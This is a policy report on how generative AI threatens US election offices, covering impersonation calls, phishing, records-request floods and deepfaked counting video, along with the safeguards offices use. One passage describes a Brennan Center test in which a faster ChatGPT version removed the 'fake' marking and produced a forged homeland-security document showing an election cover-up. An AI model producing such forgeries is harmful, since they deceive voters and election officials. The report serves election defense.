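# Ian Vandewalker on AI Risks to Election Administration and Safeguards for Officials

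## Why Vandewalker looks at election offices as well as voters

Ian Vandewalker is a lawyer who works on US elections at the Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. The center's staff page, *Ian Vandewalker*, lists him as senior counsel and manager in the Elections and Government Program, working on money in politics and disinformation. No publication by Vandewalker on artificial intelligence (AI) is easy to find, and colleagues including Lawrence Norden and Mekela Panditharatne wrote the center's signed work on AI and election offices. However, Vandewalker's 2020 report on voting disinformation already contains several of the safeguards the center now urges against AI.

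Election offices are the state, county and municipal bodies that register voters, run polling places and count ballots. The United States has thousands of them, many with very few staff, and each works under its state's law. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Norden, the center's vice president for elections and government, explained that state and local governments run elections, while Congress can set some minimum standards for federal contests, supply money and create voluntary programs for election offices.

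After Russia tried to break into election-related systems in 2016, much of the federal help for election offices came through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which provided training, free security services and expert advice. Norden said that much of this support had disappeared in the previous year and a half. He also thought many officials would turn it down if it came back, because they no longer trust the federal government and their former contacts there have left. A county clerk who faces an unfamiliar attack in 2026 therefore relies mostly on the state.

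### The 2020 report

Vandewalker (2020) began with voters in *Digital Disinformation and Vote Suppression*, a report on deceptive practices, meaning false information spread to trick people out of voting. It appeared that September, during a pandemic that had pushed many election offices into last-minute rule changes. Some of its examples did not involve the internet. Flyers in Franklin County, Ohio, in 2004 told Republicans to vote on Tuesday and Democrats on Wednesday. During the Texas presidential primary in March 2020, robocalls (automated phone calls) told people they could vote "tomorrow." Social media let the same lies reach far more people, and let the people spreading them choose whom to target. It also brought in foreign operators. Vandewalker told Government Technology that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm with Kremlin connections, had been active in 2016 and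 still was.

Vandewalker looks at election offices because of their role in correcting disinformation. Prosecutions come after the election, too late to prevent the damage to voters. A correction can reach voters in time, but it has to come from a source they know and trust, which for questions about when and where to vote is the election office. Vandewalker therefore called state and local election officials "the most important actors" in dealing with this kind of disinformation.

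Election offices are worth attacking for the same reason. Someone who takes over an office's website, or builds a convincing copy, can post false information where voters would go to check it. Vandewalker thought this was perhaps the most serious threat to officials' ability to inform the public and keep its trust.

The Brennan Center report covers two forms of the attack, spoofing and hacking. In spoofing, the attacker sets up a look-alike site or account. In 2019, an impostor used the address "uspsdelivery-service.com" in a phishing campaign, which means posing as a trusted sender to obtain passwords, data or access. In hacking, the attacker breaks into a real site or account. Hackers shut down the website of the election commission in Knox County, Tennessee, for an hour on the day of a primary and disrupted the publication of early results.

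Vandewalker's advice to offices was mostly ordinary security practice:

- Use a .gov web address, which is harder to imitate than a .com. A survey by the security company McAfee had found fewer than two in ten counties in the expected 2020 battleground states doing so.
- Protect accounts with multifactor authentication, a login that needs a second proof of identity besides a password, and cancel departing employees' access immediately.
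- Train staff to recognize phishing, and keep backups of tools such as polling-place lookups.
- Write down who does what when a false claim appears, and rehearse it in a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through their response to an invented emergency.

Almost none of this depends on how the attacker produced the fake, so the list still applies. Vandewalker also discussed the subject with a wider audience that autumn in Election SOS's webinar *Covering Disinformation Ahead of the 2020 Election*, which included a part on how officials could prepare.

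### What AI adds

Someone can disrupt an election by deceiving voters, or by deceiving, overloading or frightening the people who run it. The second approach can work without changing any voter's mind. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, can help with both. The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) sets out the center's basic claim that the tactics are old and AI makes them cheaper, faster, larger in scale and harder to see through.

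The usual example is a robocall that went out on the eve of the New Hampshire primary in January 2024. It imitated President Joe Biden using voice cloning, in which software learns from recordings of a person to produce speech that sounds like them. The call urged people to stay out of a write-in campaign for Biden and "save your vote" for the general election. A political operative later admitted to commissioning it, and the audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make. The trick was nearly identical to the Texas robocall of 2020, except that it used a voice listeners would recognize, which cost almost nothing to produce.

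The call was aimed at voters, though, and the $1 covers only making the recording, not placing the calls. The call is still indirect evidence about election offices, since anyone who can clone a president's voice for $1 can also clone that of a secretary of state, whose instructions a county clerk has some reason to obey. In March 2024 the Brennan Center said it was especially worried about such fakes affecting the "nuts and bolts of election administration." By then it had rehearsed the problem with Arizona officials. *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024) opens with that exercise.

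The threat of overload is better documented. Most states let private citizens challenge other voters' registrations. Before the 2022 election, a handful of activists in Georgia challenged close to 100,000 registrations by crudely matching the voter rolls against sources such as change-of-address lists and tax records. In one Georgia county, an organization challenged more than 6 percent of all registered voters, and county staff had to check tens of thousands of people before the election. The Brennan Center expected AI to make this worse and pointed to EagleAI, a tool whose makers advertise AI-based matching. It compares voter data with doubtful sources such as online obituaries and prepares the challenge forms in a few clicks. In one demonstration, it also stored the forms so that activists could file them on the last permitted day, when officials have the least time to review them.

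The Georgia flood, which happened without AI, shows that a few people can lawfully swamp an election office. Vandewalker's claim that AI will make this easy for more people is a forecast, which other organizations have also made. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (2024) describes a scenario in which officials receive an AI-assisted flood of fake forms or complaints. It suggests adding some "friction" to the submission process, finding people to sort real complaints from fakes and duplicates, and preparing standard replies. In another scenario, someone threatens board members to keep them from certifying the result.

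The idea that AI only scales up what already exists is harder to defend in cybersecurity. The Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023) recommended practices that experts had urged on election offices "for over a decade." By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos could reportedly find software flaws that the most experienced human experts would miss. The Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026) treated this as a heightened threat but not a new one. That is right about the defenses, since offices still have to update their software and retire old equipment. It is less convincing about the attacks, because finding a flaw that no expert would have found does more than make an old method easier. Paper records offer a protection that does not depend on software. Norden told Hendrix that virtually every vote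 in the country now leaves one, with Louisiana the main exception, so officials can check the paper if a count looks wrong.

### What state deepfake laws cover

Legislatures have responded to AI in elections mainly by regulating deepfakes in campaign media. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. In a September 2024 comment to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the Brennan Center (2024) counted 19 states and the District of Columbia with laws on election-related deepfakes and other deceptive media. By May 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 29 states, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Experts Warn of Political Campaigns Made Fake by AI* (2026), and a Maryland bill was waiting for the governor's signature. Most of these laws require a disclosure on political ads and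 similar media rather than banning deepfakes.

Even a disclosure rule is hard to draft. The FCC had proposed on-air labels for any radio or television political ad with AI-generated content. Daniel Weiner, Yasmin Abusaif and Eric Petry, who signed the Brennan Center comment, supported the idea but agreed with critics that labels would soon mean nothing if they appeared on every ad containing any AI content. They wanted labels only where the manipulation would give a reasonable viewer or listener a substantially different understanding of what took place. They answered free speech objections by arguing that a disclosure rule informs voters without stopping anyone from speaking.

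Even if every state adopted that test and enforced it well, a rule about political advertising would not cover a cloned voice on the phone to a county clerk, ten thousand challenge forms, or a threat sent to an official's home. Fraud, computer intrusion and threats are already crimes, but Vandewalker's point that prosecution comes after the election applies here too. The FCC has ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the existing limits on robocalls, and that rule also protects the people who receive mass calls. An office under attack needs trained staff, verified channels and spare capacity, which a labeling statute does not provide.

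### Whether the threat was overstated

Many researchers think the alarm about AI and elections was greater than events justified. Before the 2024 vote, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called deepfakes of the presidential candidates "few and inconsequential" in *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process*. Its *AI and Elections* judged AI's actual effects that year "far less than originally feared." In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded from the evidence on 2024 that the predicted outsized effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI. Even the announcement for CSMaP's *Has the AI Election Threat Materialized?*, a 2024 event that the Brennan Center co-sponsored, acknowledged that no deluge of deepfakes had come so far and that people had quickly debunked most of those that appeared.

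Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues (2025) gave the Brennan Center's fullest answer in February 2025, in *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*. They asked whether the fears and promises about AI had been overhyped and replied "Yes and no." They said that AI had not transformed the election and that the worst cases had not happened, but that foreign governments had run copycat news sites filled with apparently AI-written stories, campaigns had used AI to imitate opponents, and activists had used it in voter suppression efforts. Panditharatne and colleagues expected these experiments to become routine within a few years.

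This only partly answers Simon and Altay, because it responds to a finding about the past with a prediction. But the two sides are also measuring different things. Whether deepfakes influenced votes in 2024 has little bearing on whether a clerk will give a password to a convincing caller. R Street itself separates misinformation about candidates from misinformation about the election process. It told voters to worry about the second kind and warned that improving tools could make 2026 worse.

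Tests in 2026 support the claim about cost, at least for forgeries. Norden told Hendrix that the center's researchers asked ChatGPT for a federal document that would show a cover-up of election fraud. One version of the model declined and offered a joke document, marked as fake, from a "Department of Hypothetical Security." A faster version then removed the marking and put in the Department of Homeland Security within a second. In October, Ahmed and Doyle reran the center's spring tests on six image generators for *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (2026) and found real safety improvements at only one company. These tests show what the tools will make, but not that anyone used such a forgery against an election office.

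The 2025 agenda covers much more than deepfakes. Panditharatne and colleagues grouped their proposals under eight headings, and most concern AI companies, campaigns or government in general. They include disclosure of training data, liability for developers, labels on manipulated political media, and bans on deepfakes likely to suppress votes. A few would help election offices indirectly. Privacy rules, for instance, would make it harder to gather personal data that someone could use to intimidate an official.

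The last two headings deal with election offices directly. On security, the authors asked Congress and the states to pay for new equipment, training and statewide "cyber navigators," specialists who help local offices with security. They also wanted tools that let offices embed digital authentication markers in official content, and federal oversight of election system vendors' security practices. On administration, they proposed standards for officials' own use of AI, a system for reporting harms, and audits of high-risk tools. Where AI helps maintain voter rolls or verify signatures on mail ballots, they wanted bias testing, error monitoring and human review of decisions, especially those flagged as high-risk.

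The authors wanted CISA to be the lead federal agency in testing the authentication tools with election offices, but by August 2026 Norden was describing an agency that had largely withdrawn from such work. They had hedged against this by addressing nearly every proposal to the states as well as to Congress. Election offices still need help. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that Isabel Linzer and Lia Merivaki told researchers meeting in Washington days before the 2026 midterms that officials lack the money and expertise to keep up with AI, and that they need closer coordination with AI companies and civil society.

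## Impersonated officials and AI-written phishing

In December 2023 the office of Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, ran a two-day tabletop exercise on how AI could disrupt the 2024 election. The secretary of state is the chief election official in Arizona, as in most states. Fontes's office worked with the Brennan Center, the Institute for the Future (a nonprofit forecasting organization) and the Elections Group (consultants to election offices). Harris and colleagues based the advice in their May 2024 guide on this exercise.

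Participants came from 14 of the state's 15 counties and included county election officials, IT staff, law enforcement, emergency managers, and people from CISA and the National Guard. Most worked in ten teams of eight to ten people, each running an imaginary county. Every team got a security budget to spend on things like anti-phishing training, backup phone and internet connections, or multifactor authentication. The organizers deliberately made the budget too small to buy everything. They then adjusted the emergencies to each team's purchases, so a team that had paid for anti-phishing training never faced the phishing attack. That rule makes people think about priorities, but it assumes that training always works, so a county cannot learn from the exercise how much protection its money would buy.

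The attacks included emails and texts that seemed to come from the state's election security office and tried to collect login details. They also included a fake recording of a state official and AI-made photos that appeared to show an election official involved in a crime. The organizers used free or cheap tools that need no special skill. With Fontes's consent, they also made deepfake videos of the secretary from material on the office's X account. Michael Waldman, the Brennan Center's president, found the likeness unnerving and writes in *The Danger of Deepfakes to Democracy* (2024) that the organizers quickly locked the recording away.

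Most participants did not learn what was fake until the end of the second day, but they had grown suspicious by then. Many were asking callers for credentials and using group chats they had set up with the secretary of state's office and law enforcement to check what they heard. Harris and colleagues do not say how many teams obeyed a fake instruction before that point, which would have been the most useful number from the exercise.

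### The call to close early

In one of the scenarios, which Waldman describes, a local official gets an urgent call on a hectic Election Day that appears to come from the secretary of state. The caller says there has been a court order and "You need to shut down an hour early." The guide includes a voicemail with the opposite instruction, to keep the polls open for an extra hour. Closing early would turn away people who had a right to vote, while staying open without a real order would produce late ballots and a dispute over whether to count them.

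The caller's story is plausible because courts do sometimes change polling hours on Election Day. The supposed caller has authority over elections in the state, and the deadline makes checking feel like a delay. A cloned voice also removes a clue that might have exposed an ordinary impostor. By 2023 the Brennan Center was reporting that a clip shorter than 30 seconds could be enough to clone a voice, and most election officials speak in public as part of the job.

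Waldman advises taking a breath and calling the secretary of state's office back. This call-back check works without anyone having to judge whether the voice sounded real, because the forger controls the incoming call but not the office's real phone line. The worker has to use a number already on file, never one the caller supplies. The secretary's staff say there is no court order, so the polls stay open and the state can warn other counties.

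Harris and colleagues suggest a dedicated number that staff and polling place captains can call about any unusual or urgent request. They also recommend code words agreed in person, questions that only a real colleague could answer, and replying through a different channel from the one used for the request. They also suggest asking a person on a video call to raise a hand, but this test is probably less reliable now. In NOTUS's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren’t Prepared*, Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that deepfakes are no longer as easy to spot by their old visual flaws.

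A call-back check fails if nobody answers. The state's lines may be busy on Election Day, and in another of the guide's scenarios AI-generated calls jam an office's phones. Harris and colleagues therefore tell offices to separate internal lines from public ones and keep a confidential list of backup numbers. An office also needs a rule to follow until someone confirms the change, and the sensible one is to keep the posted hours. The check also depends on the worker finding the request unusual, and a routine request may not arouse suspicion.

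Officials in other states doubted that a fake call from their secretary of state would fool them. In 2024 the Bipartisan Policy Center held five tabletop exercises, in Georgia, Pennsylvania, Michigan, North Carolina and Ohio. When the organizers proposed such a call about something like new rules for provisional ballots, officials quickly dismissed it, because nobody announces a major policy change in a personal phone call. Some said they would check with their counterparts elsewhere in a group chat before believing it. Officials thought it more likely that someone would impersonate a lesser-known local official in a call to temporary poll workers.

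The point about poll workers improves on Waldman's scenario, since a temporary worker is unlikely to know the usual channels or belong to the group chat. The officials' confidence in themselves deserves more caution, because they were discussing a call they already knew was fake, and a court order on Election Day might well arrive at short notice. In Arizona, where people encountered the fakes without warning, checking took time to become a habit.

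NOTUS reports that in July 2025 attackers targeted members of Congress with phishing calls imitating Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. These calls are a closer parallel to the Arizona scenario than the 2024 Biden robocall, which went to thousands of voters, because they used a cloned voice to reach particular officials. They are not evidence that anyone has made such a call to a county clerk.

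### Phishing before and after AI

Phishing attacks on election offices have a longer record. A few days before the 2016 presidential election, Russian military intelligence attacked an election system vendor. According to the Brennan Center's 2023 account, this let the hackers create email addresses that looked like the vendor's and send infected attachments to 122 local election officials. Opening an attachment gave the hackers unlimited access to the computer. The FBI later confirmed that they had breached two county election departments. In Washington County, Florida, they reached voter files, though there was no evidence that they compromised the files or affected the count. In October 2021 the FBI warned of another campaign seeking login credentials from election officials in nine states. Harris and colleagues add that phishing emails went to election workers in Pennsylvania before the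 2022 primary and increased 291 percent in Arizona before that state's primary.

None of these attacks needed generative AI. Two confirmed breaches from 122 targets is a low success rate, but at that rate an attacker who wrote to all of the country's nearly 10,000 local election officials would get into about 160 offices. This estimate is rough, since a wider campaign would also attract attention sooner. A chatbot removes most of the human work of writing so many messages.

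AI also removes some of the signs staff have learned to look for. Phishing emails used to contain odd spelling and grammar, but a chatbot can write fluently in languages the attacker does not speak and add personal detail. In the guide's example, officials receive emails that seem to come from the secretary of state's office or the Department of Homeland Security and that use regional language and sensitive information. The messages seem individually written for each person, but the details come from stolen databases and social media. They tell officials to set up two-factor authentication for the state election system, as real security experts have advised for years. Elizabeth Howard, who co-wrote the guide, showed California legislators the same example in the slides *Artificial Intelligence and Elections*. Training staff to spot bad writing will not help with an email like this. They have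 to look at what it asks them to do and confirm the request separately.

It is harder to say how much AI has increased phishing. The Brennan Center cited the security company Zscaler, which reported a 47 percent rise in phishing attacks in 2022 and named AI as a major cause. That rise is hard to attribute to chatbots, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. AI also helps defenders, because filters that learn from large collections of legitimate email get better at detecting fraudulent messages. In 2023 the center thought it unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

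### Logins, web addresses and accounts

Vandewalker's 2020 report already recommended multifactor authentication and .gov addresses. Multifactor authentication protects an office even after a worker gives away a password, because the attacker also needs the worker's phone or another device. In the Brennan Center's 2026 article on AI cyberattacks, Derek Tisler cites a survey in which most states had adopted recommended protections for their voter registration databases, such as requiring multifactor authentication for every user.

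Multifactor authentication would not have stopped the 2016 emails, which relied on an infected attachment and did not need a password. It can also fail if a worker enters the second code on a fake login page. The Brennan Center's 2023 article listed voice recognition as an option for the second proof, even though it also explained how easily scammers can clone a voice.

Anyone can buy a .com or .org address, yet the Bipartisan Policy Center found in 2024 that only 31 percent of election office websites used .gov. Some offices share control of their site with the rest of the county, and others have no IT staff to manage the switch. A county that displays its old address on government vehicles would also have to pay to update them. A .gov address doesn't stop someone from breaking into the real site, and it helps only people who look at the address. In one of the guide's scenarios, a copy of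 a county website posts fake vote records with people's names attached. If that page circulates as a screenshot, many people will never see its address.

Verified social media accounts have a similar weakness, and their badges can mislead because some platforms sell verification. An impostor may therefore be verified while the real office is not. After X changed its rules, impostors posed as the IRS and the Illinois Department of Transportation. Real offices can also struggle to get verified. One participant in the Bipartisan Policy Center's exercises had to send Facebook an ID five times. Harris and colleagues advise offices to register their names even on platforms they do not plan to use, link every account to the official website, and search regularly for impostors, ideally every day from the week before voting begins. These measures do not reach private WhatsApp groups, where someone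 may be sharing the wrong drop box locations.

### Proving that official media is real

Los Angeles County's registrar reported that someone used AI during California's June 2026 primary to manipulate official, publicly available video of ballot counting and support claims of fraud, according to Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*. The Brennan Center had described a very similar attack in 2023, when officials worried that someone could alter genuine video of election workers to show them destroying ballots. President Donald Trump was casting doubt on the results (NPR, *California's attorney general refutes Trump's baseless claim of election fraud*, 2026), which gave the fakes a receptive audience. PolitiFact (2026) also debunked an AI image of someone stuffing a California ballot box, partly because the lettering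 on the box was warped. Altered footage of a real counting room may not contain such an easy clue.

An office can publish the original, but people still need a way to tell which version is real. One approach is to label AI-generated content, but forgers can remove the labels. Waldman says that Norden and a software expert needed less than 30 seconds to strip the watermarks that Meta's labeling system relied on. An image without a label is therefore not necessarily genuine.

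The Bipartisan Policy Center suggested giving priority to marking official government communications instead. An election office has a strong incentive to keep its own mark intact. But the mark has to be tied to the file's contents. The Brennan Center warned that a forger could keep the visible watermark on a certificate of electors, the document that names a state's presidential electors, while changing the names. A digital signature would reveal the change, because software checks the signature against the file and reports a mismatch if anyone has altered the file.

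Both approaches depend on someone checking. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026, requires large developers to put machine-readable labels in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to give users a detection tool. Compliance Week, citing Indicator's investigation of thirteen companies, reported that several platforms still lacked the tools. Chatbots, which many people would think to ask, are not much help. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in October that most of them did not check for the labels. When Brennan Center researchers had earlier asked chatbots whether fake images were authentic, most got it wrong, even with images they had generated themselves. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that they failed again in the center's follow-up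 test after the law took effect.

Specialized detectors also make the opposite mistake of labeling authentic images AI-generated. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five tools and found that together they mislabeled 13.33 percent of authentic images. One tool was wrong about 40 percent of them. For an election office this may be the worse error, because someone could run a genuine photo of the vote count through a detector and post the result as proof of forgery. Signed media is still useful to journalists and other officials who know how to check it, but it will do little for most voters until their apps can read the signatures.

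### Rehearsing the response

In their guide, Harris and colleagues recommend a timed drill in which staff post a message to every official social media account and update the website, with a goal of 30 minutes or less. The drill reveals ordinary problems, such as a forgotten password or a website that only another department can edit. They also recommend an on-call schedule, a second channel for staff to confirm facts with each other, and printed copies of the emergency contact list. Several of those contacts are at CISA, which now offers much less help, so offices still using their 2024 list need to revise it.

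Participants in the Bipartisan Policy Center's exercises warned against answering too fast, because having to withdraw a denial can do more harm than a delay. The 30-minute goal is compatible with this warning if the 30 minutes start once the office knows the facts. Preparation also helps establish the facts. If a doctored clip seems to show workers throwing out votes, for example, officials can explain that old ballots awaiting disposal go in different bags and areas from ballots waiting to be counted.

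During the June primary, staff at the Los Angeles County registrar's office answered false claims in real time, including one that the late basketball player Kobe Bryant had voted. Vargas (2026), in *How LA County registrar's office fights election misinformation*, reported that they were using the lessons to prepare for November. Harris and colleagues also advise officials to ask a lawyer beforehand whether state law prohibits impersonating them. This matters because, as Powers Gardner and Cleland note, a jury acquitted the consultant behind the Biden robocall on every state charge after the defense argued that the laws did not fit the facts.

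### Whether established practice is still enough

Tisler argued in 2026 that AI-assisted attacks differ from earlier ones "only in degree — not in kind," so election offices' existing defenses will still work. Some security experts with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos agreed, noting that a human researcher could have found the flaws it uncovered. Tisler also pointed out that officials plan for technology failures. States require backups such as pre-printed ballots and paper pollbooks, so voting can continue even if an attack succeeds.

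But those defenses need people to run them. The Brennan Center reported in 2023 that nearly a third of offices had no full-time staff, and many depend on another part of local government for IT support.

Tisler's case is strongest for the vote count, where paper records remain useful however clever the attack. Voter registration databases and office email have no equivalent protection, since backups can restore lost data but can't undo the theft of information.

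On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against targets around the world, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not name the agencies involved. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, some of them on state and local governments. The period the FBI described includes the November 3 midterm elections, but neither statement is evidence that attackers hit an election office.

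Beyond the usual checklist, the FBI urged organizations to respond to incidents faster and reconsider which software flaws they fix first, according to CircleID's *FBI Calls for Faster Cyber Defenses as AI Accelerates Attacks*. It also wants automatic containment, in which software isolates a suspected intrusion without waiting for a person, according to Constantin (2026) in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. ARTEX is an automated hacking tool that attackers have used since at least August. For payments, though, the FBI wants human approval, which serves much the same purpose as a call-back check.

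Harris and colleagues had earlier suggested only that offices "consider" software that continuously monitors devices and responds to threats. Such software matters much more against an automated attack, since a clerk who works alone cannot watch the network overnight.

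## Mass records requests, harassment and the resources to cope

A clerk who works alone also has to answer public records requests, which are legal demands for government documents. Officials often call them FOIA requests, after the federal Freedom of Information Act, but state law governs requests sent to a county. An office can't put them aside, as Green's *FOIA-Flooded Elections*, a 2024 law review article, explains. State laws presume that government records are open, and the requester's identity and motive generally don't matter. Thirty-eight states set a deadline for responding. Eight of them require a response within three days or less, and 27 of the 38 allow no extensions. Seventeen states impose criminal penalties and fines on officials who knowingly and willfully break the law.

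To answer a request, staff have to find the records, work out which ones the public may see, and redact private details about voters. One Milwaukee official received requests for 34 types of election document, from poll books to spoiled ballots. Staff have to create some of the records people ask for, such as a list of people who voted even though their mail ballots came back as undeliverable. The law can also be unclear. Before the 2022 midterms, the Texas secretary of state told counties to keep voted ballots closed to the public for 22 months. A few days later, the state's attorney general said people could see them as soon as a county had its unofficial result. County officials risked prosecution if they followed the wrong interpretation.

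Even one request can take weeks. In a Minnesota case that Green describes, someone asked Hennepin County for employee emails containing any of 20 keywords. The county expected a computer search to find about 8,700 messages. It estimated that reviewing and redacting them, at about two minutes each, would take more than 290 hours, or over seven weeks of full-time work.

### The flood after the 2020 election

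Maricopa County, Arizona, received 100 election-related records requests in 2019 and nearly 1,200 in 2022. A North Carolina election official counted 16 in 2018 and 171 in 2022. An Oregon clerk interviewed for EVIC's *The Impact of Public Records Requests on Local Election Officials* used to get two or three in an election cycle but was getting that many a day by the time of the interview.

Mass records requests are hard on small offices. Nearly half of all election offices have at most one full-time employee, according to the Brennan Center. One Florida election worker said requests took up 60 or 70 percent of his time. Shortly before the 2022 midterms, an official in Kent County, Michigan, posted that he was answering questions about the 2020 election 48 hours before his wedding.

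Many of the requests came from templates. At a 2022 summit hosted by Mike Lindell, a businessman who promotes claims of election fraud, speakers explained how to request election records and supplied forms. Some people submitted the forms with "insert county here" still on them. County News reported that almost all the requests in Jackson County, Oregon, copied a template or used nearly identical wording. They asked for cast vote records, electronic records of how people voted. Maine's secretary of state told Just Security about copied requests that included terms not used in Maine elections.

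Green thinks many of these requesters were sincere, which makes the problem harder to solve. A Census Bureau survey put the number of Coloradans who said they were registered to vote at about 3.2 million, while the state's figure was 4.4 million. The survey undercounts because many people skip it or leave questions blank. People who did not know this thought more than a million voters were unaccounted for and demanded records. The state's explanation did little to calm them.

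Kimball, in *Unduly Burdensome Public Records Requests and their Effects on Local Election Officials*, reported on a 2024 survey about how such requests affected offices. The survey sampled 659 local officials, according to Cuillier in *A Request Too Far*. Sixty-two percent agreed that unduly burdensome requests significantly impeded their work, and 72 percent said that a few requests took up a disproportionate amount of time. About 13 percent said they received no unduly burdensome requests. The officials decided for themselves which requests were unduly burdensome, and the requesters might have disagreed.

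### What AI adds

Copied records requests are at least easy to recognize. When every county in a state gets the same letter, the state can draft one reply for all of them or handle the responses itself. The Brennan Center warned in 2023 that generative AI could remove this advantage by letting one group produce hundreds or thousands of requests that differ in wording and subject and seem to come from different people. Mark Earley, the elections supervisor in Leon County, Florida, was among the officials who feared that AI would make an existing problem worse.

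Suppose 200 requests reach one office and each takes three hours to answer. That comes to 600 hours, or 15 forty-hour weeks for one worker. To meet a deadline of ten working days, the office would need seven or eight people doing nothing else. If all 200 requests were identical, the office could do one three-hour search and send everyone the same reply. At five minutes per reply, the whole job would take about 20 hours.

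The extra work depends on what the AI varies. If a chatbot only rephrases the same request for cast vote records, someone has to read every version but can send the same file each time. The office has to run 200 separate searches only if the requests also cover different subjects. Kimball's results also suggest that the number of requests is only part of the burden, since one person with a long list of keywords can occupy an office for weeks without using AI.

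The flood of records requests to election offices after 2020 is well documented, but people produced those requests with templates. No published case appears to show AI generating such a flood. The closest evidence comes from other parts of government and is mixed.

Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records hears appeals when an agency refuses a records request. Downard (2026), in *Right-To-Know In PA During The Age Of AI*, reported that appeals rose 23 percent in 2025, to 3,970, and that December set a monthly record. The office's director, Liz Wagenseller, linked the rise to AI and described long filings full of inaccuracies, some citing court cases that do not exist. WPSU (2026) reported 705 appeals against county governments that year, but this figure covers all county business, not only elections. The head of the state's county commissioners' association told Downard that the evidence of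 widespread AI use was mostly anecdotal.

In Albuquerque, the city clerk suspects that AI is behind a record number of requests, more than 16,000 in a year. However, the Albuquerque Journal's *Public records in the age of artificial intelligence* describes people requesting police videos to post on YouTube for money, often in nearly identical words. These requests are closer to the old template method than to the varied requests the Brennan Center feared. The director of a New Mexico open-government group told the newspaper that East Coast cities and counties received malicious floods of requests during the last presidential election, but the director did not attribute them to AI.

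AI can add to officials' work even when nobody means harm. Eichler (2026) writes in *ICO issues guidance on AI-generated FOI requests* that the UK's information regulator issued guidance for councils after staff reported more AI-generated requests that misquote the law or need a lot of clarification.

### Reducing the load without shutting people out

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency that advises election offices, recommends in its *Best Practices* (2025) a written records policy and an online "reading room" for popular documents. Staff can then answer requests for those documents with a link. This works well for template requests but less well for requests on scattered subjects. Posting records may also prompt more requests. Green cites a federal immigration official who found that "the more information we release the more information is requested." Only 48 percent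 of the officials in Kimball's survey supported posting common records in advance, though most of the others were neutral.

Standard replies save the most work when one office handles requests for many others. A 2023 Washington State law sends all requests for records from the statewide voter database to the secretary of state (Yoder and Tan 2024), so the state's 39 counties no longer have to answer them separately. A central office can also notice when several counties have received versions of the same demand, which a single clerk cannot. Wisconsin's election commission wanted a state office to take on some of this work, but the legislature's finance committee rejected the plan in 2023.

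To screen out automated requests, the Brennan Center suggested requiring a person to file each one and using a CAPTCHA, an online test meant to tell people from software. It acknowledged that AI increasingly passes these tests and that offices would have to make other arrangements for people with disabilities or poor internet access. A CAPTCHA also wouldn't stop a person from pasting in a chatbot's text.

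Washington's records law lets an agency refuse multiple automated requests from the same person within 24 hours if it can show that answering them would excessively interfere with its other essential work. Someone could get around this rule by filing under many names. Pennsylvania's Senate Bill 431 would go much further and let an agency reject a request on "reasonable suspicion" that AI generated it. The bill had passed a committee but not the full Senate when Downard wrote about it in February 2026.

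A dispute in the borough of Bath, Pennsylvania, also shows why the wording matters. Michael Long, who had no legal training, used AI subscriptions costing about $300 a month to pursue questions about public money there. He called AI "the only realistic option available." The borough's manager estimated that the dispute had cost it more than $200,000 in legal fees, on an annual budget of $1.5 million, and a judge sanctioned Long $1,000 for frivolous and bad-faith filings. A rule against AI-written requests would have stopped Long's first honest question along with everything that followed. The bill's sponsor, Senator Tracy Pennycuick, says that people with genuine questions must not be blocked, but the text Downard quotes makes no exception for them.

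Rules about requesters' conduct are fairer. In Connecticut, an agency can ask the state's Freedom of Information Commission for relief from a "vexatious" requester. The agency has to swear to its account, and the commission considers the number and scope of the requests and the person's pattern of behavior. It can excuse the agency from answering that person for up to a year. This process protects people who use AI responsibly, but it is slow and offers little help against mass requests sent under invented names.

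Officials prefer fees. In Kimball's survey, 83 percent supported charging extra for excessive search and redaction time, and one said that people who receive a bill "pretty quickly back off." Kimball warned against using fees to scare people away. Fees may deter people with serious questions and little money as quickly as they deter people who never wanted the records.

The remaining option is to increase the office's own capacity. El Paso County, Colorado, hired an extra person for its ten-person elections division to handle requests. Only 37 percent of the surveyed officials supported more records staff, while 77 percent wanted better use of technology. Votebeat reported in 2023 that counties often had no system for tracking requests, so even basic software could help. Route Fifty's *How public records requests could help ‘fight AI with AI’* (2026) presents AI as a way for overstretched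 agencies to handle the growing volume of requests. AI could shorten a search like the one in Hennepin County, but someone would still need to check the redactions, because a mistake could release a voter's private information. For an election office facing varied requests, shared staff and better search tools look more promising than trying to detect AI, because they help regardless of who or what wrote the request.

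### Threats and harassment

Records requests can also become a form of harassment. Celia Nabor, an election official in Maricopa County, resigned after the 2022 midterms, partly because of the stress of the flood of requests. People then requested all of her texts and emails and asked whether she and the staff had been disciplined. An online mob posted her home address, and one person wrote, "Find her."

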